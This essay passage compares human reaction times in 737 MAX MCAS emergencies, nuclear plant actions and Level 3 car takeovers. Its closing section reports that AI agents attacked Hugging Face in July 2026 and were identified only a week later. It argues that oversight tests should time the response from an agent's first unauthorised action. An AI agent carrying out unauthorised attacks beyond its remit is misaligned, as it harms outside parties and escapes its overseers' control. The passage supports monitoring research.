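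The engineer asked whether training would make pilots fast enough, or whether Boeing should design MCAS on the assumption that some would be too slow. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing those documents with the FAA. The chief project engineer said he learned of the finding only while preparing for his 2020 interview with the committee.

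Two pilots are far too few to estimate what share of pilots would respond too slowly, but enough to cast doubt on the assumption. If 99 percent of pilots would respond in time, only about one in 50 two-pilot tests would include a slow one.

The session did not reproduce the accidents, which happened soon after take-off and not in a tight turn. The later documents refer to a "slow reaction time scenario", which could mean that the pilot delayed on purpose, although the e-mail seems to describe what he actually did. Either way, Boeing knew that a ten-second delay could destroy the aircraft.

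The simulator tests therefore went wrong in two ways that need different remedies. No test included a faulty sensor, so a more complete scenario was needed to show how pilots would cope with one. The tests also showed that a slow response could be fatal, but Boeing did not act on that result. A better simulator would not have helped there. The missing safeguard was a rule that such a result must lead to a redesign or at least be reported to the regulator.

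Boeing's engineers raised similar concerns outside the simulator. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. After a meeting that month, Boeing decided a redesign was unnecessary. Based on a discussion among engineers and test pilots, it considered repeated activations no worse than a single one.

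### Three flights with the same fault

The NTSB examined three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS. All three crews responded, but only one landed safely.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
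| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement, fully countered the second, then used the cutout switches | 157 people died |

The pilots of Lion Air 610 repeatedly countered MCAS for about six minutes. A test that stopped at the first correct input would have counted nearly all of these responses as successes, even though the crew never stopped MCAS from activating again.

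On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to use the trim switches against it about three seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the four seconds Boeing had assumed. The crew then found the right procedure, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. MCAS pushed the nose down once more about half a minute before the crash, and the data suggest that the cutout switches were on again by then.

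Boeing argued in its defence that pilots already knew how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. The experience of the first Lion Air crew to face the fault partly supports this, since they used the cutout switches and completed their flight without knowing about MCAS. But one success shows only that a crew could survive the fault, and Boeing's safety case depended on nearly every crew doing so. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to approve the aircraft and what the crews experienced.

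### One pilot in a hundred

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated the danger of letting the aircraft keep flying, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to an unintended activation of MCAS, the FAA predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not correct the system.

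The prediction depends directly on the assumed failure rate. If one pilot in ten failed to react properly, the same calculation would give 150 crashes. To support the figure of one in 100, the FAA would have had to test about 300 pilots without a single failure.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came three months after the analysis. By then, the agency had reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser without mentioning MCAS. If 99 percent of crews could cope and only these three flights had the fault, the chance of two or more crashes would be about one in 3,400. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, but the 99 percent assumption would be plausible only if there had been a great many of them.

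The car engineers' estimate of five dangerous events in 100,000 takeover requests has the same weakness, because it depends on an assumed share of drivers who fail.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

The 737 MAX pilots faced a fault their training had not covered. Pilots can also struggle with emergencies they have practised. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, summarises the results.

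The researchers first presented emergencies the way pilots practise them, and all 18 pilots responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. The press release gives no response times or error counts, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

Testing 300 pilots on the familiar versions would have given a more precise success rate without revealing the problem. A takeover test has the same weakness if people practise responding to a takeover request before a blocked lane and are then tested on the same situation.

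Geven pointed out that ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its different forms. Casner recommended varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. A car maker could do the same in its tests by having drivers practise taking over at a motorway exit, then asking them to take over when the lane markings disappear.

Surprise may also affect people for longer than most takeover experiments last. The House report cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled. A driver may brake correctly long before then but still make a poor decision about what to do next.

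Long use of automation erodes some skills more than others. Casner (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that pilots retained their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well. Whether they kept the mental skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. This partly answers Bainbridge's worry about lost skills, since a car owner who rarely drives manually may still be able to steer and brake. It is less reassuring about judgement, because a Level 3 driver does not have to supervise the automation.

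### How nuclear regulators add a margin

Operators of nuclear power plants usually have minutes rather than seconds to respond, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still doesn't accept a successful demonstration on its own. Its 2007 guide, NUREG-1852, covers actions that staff carry out by hand after a fire. The plant's owner calculates how much time there is before damage becomes unacceptable, and how long staff need to notice the problem, decide what to do, reach the equipment and operate it. A crew then demonstrates the action. The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that covers what the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, stress and differences between crews.

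A broader guide, NUREG-0711, describes how the commission's staff review the design of control rooms and procedures. It covers tests in which crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator of the complete control room, so that the alarms, displays and procedures are tested together.

Suppose a crew has to start a pump within 30 minutes of a fire alarm. The figures are invented.

| Part of the action | Time |
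|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and decide what to do | 4 min |
| Walk to the pump | 6 min |
| Open the valves and start the pump | 5 min |
| **Demonstrated time** | **15 min** |
| Allowance for a detour around smoke | 4 min |
| Allowance for a stiff valve | 3 min |
| Allowance for a slower crew | 5 min |
| **Time required with margin** | **27 min** |

The action passes with three minutes to spare. If only 25 minutes were available, it would fail, even though the crew had needed only 15. The owner could not rely on the action and would have to protect the pump another way, such as with a fire barrier.

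A similar margin for cars could use effects that researchers have already measured. Suppose the drivers in a test have practised several takeovers and are using a mounted tablet, and the slowest responds after 3.5 seconds, with a time budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h. The margin would include allowances for a first takeover and for a hand-held device, each equal to the average effect in the review by Zhang and colleagues.

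| | Without a margin | With a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest response in the test | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| First takeover | – | 1.0 s |
| Device in the hand | – | 1.3 s |
| Hard braking from 120 km/h | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
| **Total** | **5.6 s** | **7.9 s** |

The handover passes only if the margin is left out. Even with the margin, the calculation is lenient, because it adds average delays to the time of the slowest driver, who may be delayed by more than the average. It also leaves out the difference between simulator and road. Adding the 2.9 seconds found in Munich for a confusing interface would bring the total to 10.8 seconds.

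Until a new test measures the combined effect of these delays, leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that the effect is zero. Manufacturers could object that adding the allowances together would rule out almost any emergency handover. Some of the delays may also overlap, since a driver who takes longer to put down a phone can use that time to look at the road. Both points are reasons to run the test.

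A car that fails the test can sometimes pass by driving more slowly. If its sensors detect the obstacle 233 metres ahead, the driver has 7 seconds at 120 km/h but 8.4 seconds at 100 km/h. Hard braking from 100 km/h takes up only 1.7 of the 8.4 seconds, so the driver can respond as late as 6.7 seconds after the request. That is enough time, because the response takes 5.8 seconds with the first two allowances.

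### Trained crews and ordinary drivers

Pilots and plant operators have advantages that most drivers lack. Their employers select them, train them repeatedly in simulators and give them written procedures. They are also on duty when something goes wrong, whereas a Level 3 driver may be watching a film. Most importantly, they work in teams, while a driver usually has nobody to help. According to the e-mail about Boeing's 2012 session, the four-second response was associated with good teamwork and the slow one with less of it.

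However, drivers would not necessarily do worse than the 737 MAX crews. A driver faced with a blocked lane can usually see the danger and mainly has to brake or steer, whereas the pilots had to diagnose a hidden fault from conflicting instruments. A driver can also stop the car, while a pilot has to keep flying until the aircraft reaches a runway.

The aviation evidence applies most directly to takeovers that require a diagnosis, such as silent failures or several warnings at once. If trained crews misjudge those situations, a manufacturer needs strong evidence before assuming that ordinary drivers will do better. When the takeover request is clear and the hazard is obvious, driver experiments are a better guide than aviation accidents.

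### Stopping an AI agent

Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, also rely on people to step in, but staff can't stop an agent until they know something is wrong. In an extreme case described in OpenAI's August 2026 report, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, when even an immediate shutdown would have been too late to prevent it. To show that people can regain control in time, a developer would have to measure the time from an agent's first unauthorised action, as researchers do with silent failures in cars. A test that starts with an alert measures only how quickly staff respond once monitoring has detected a problem.
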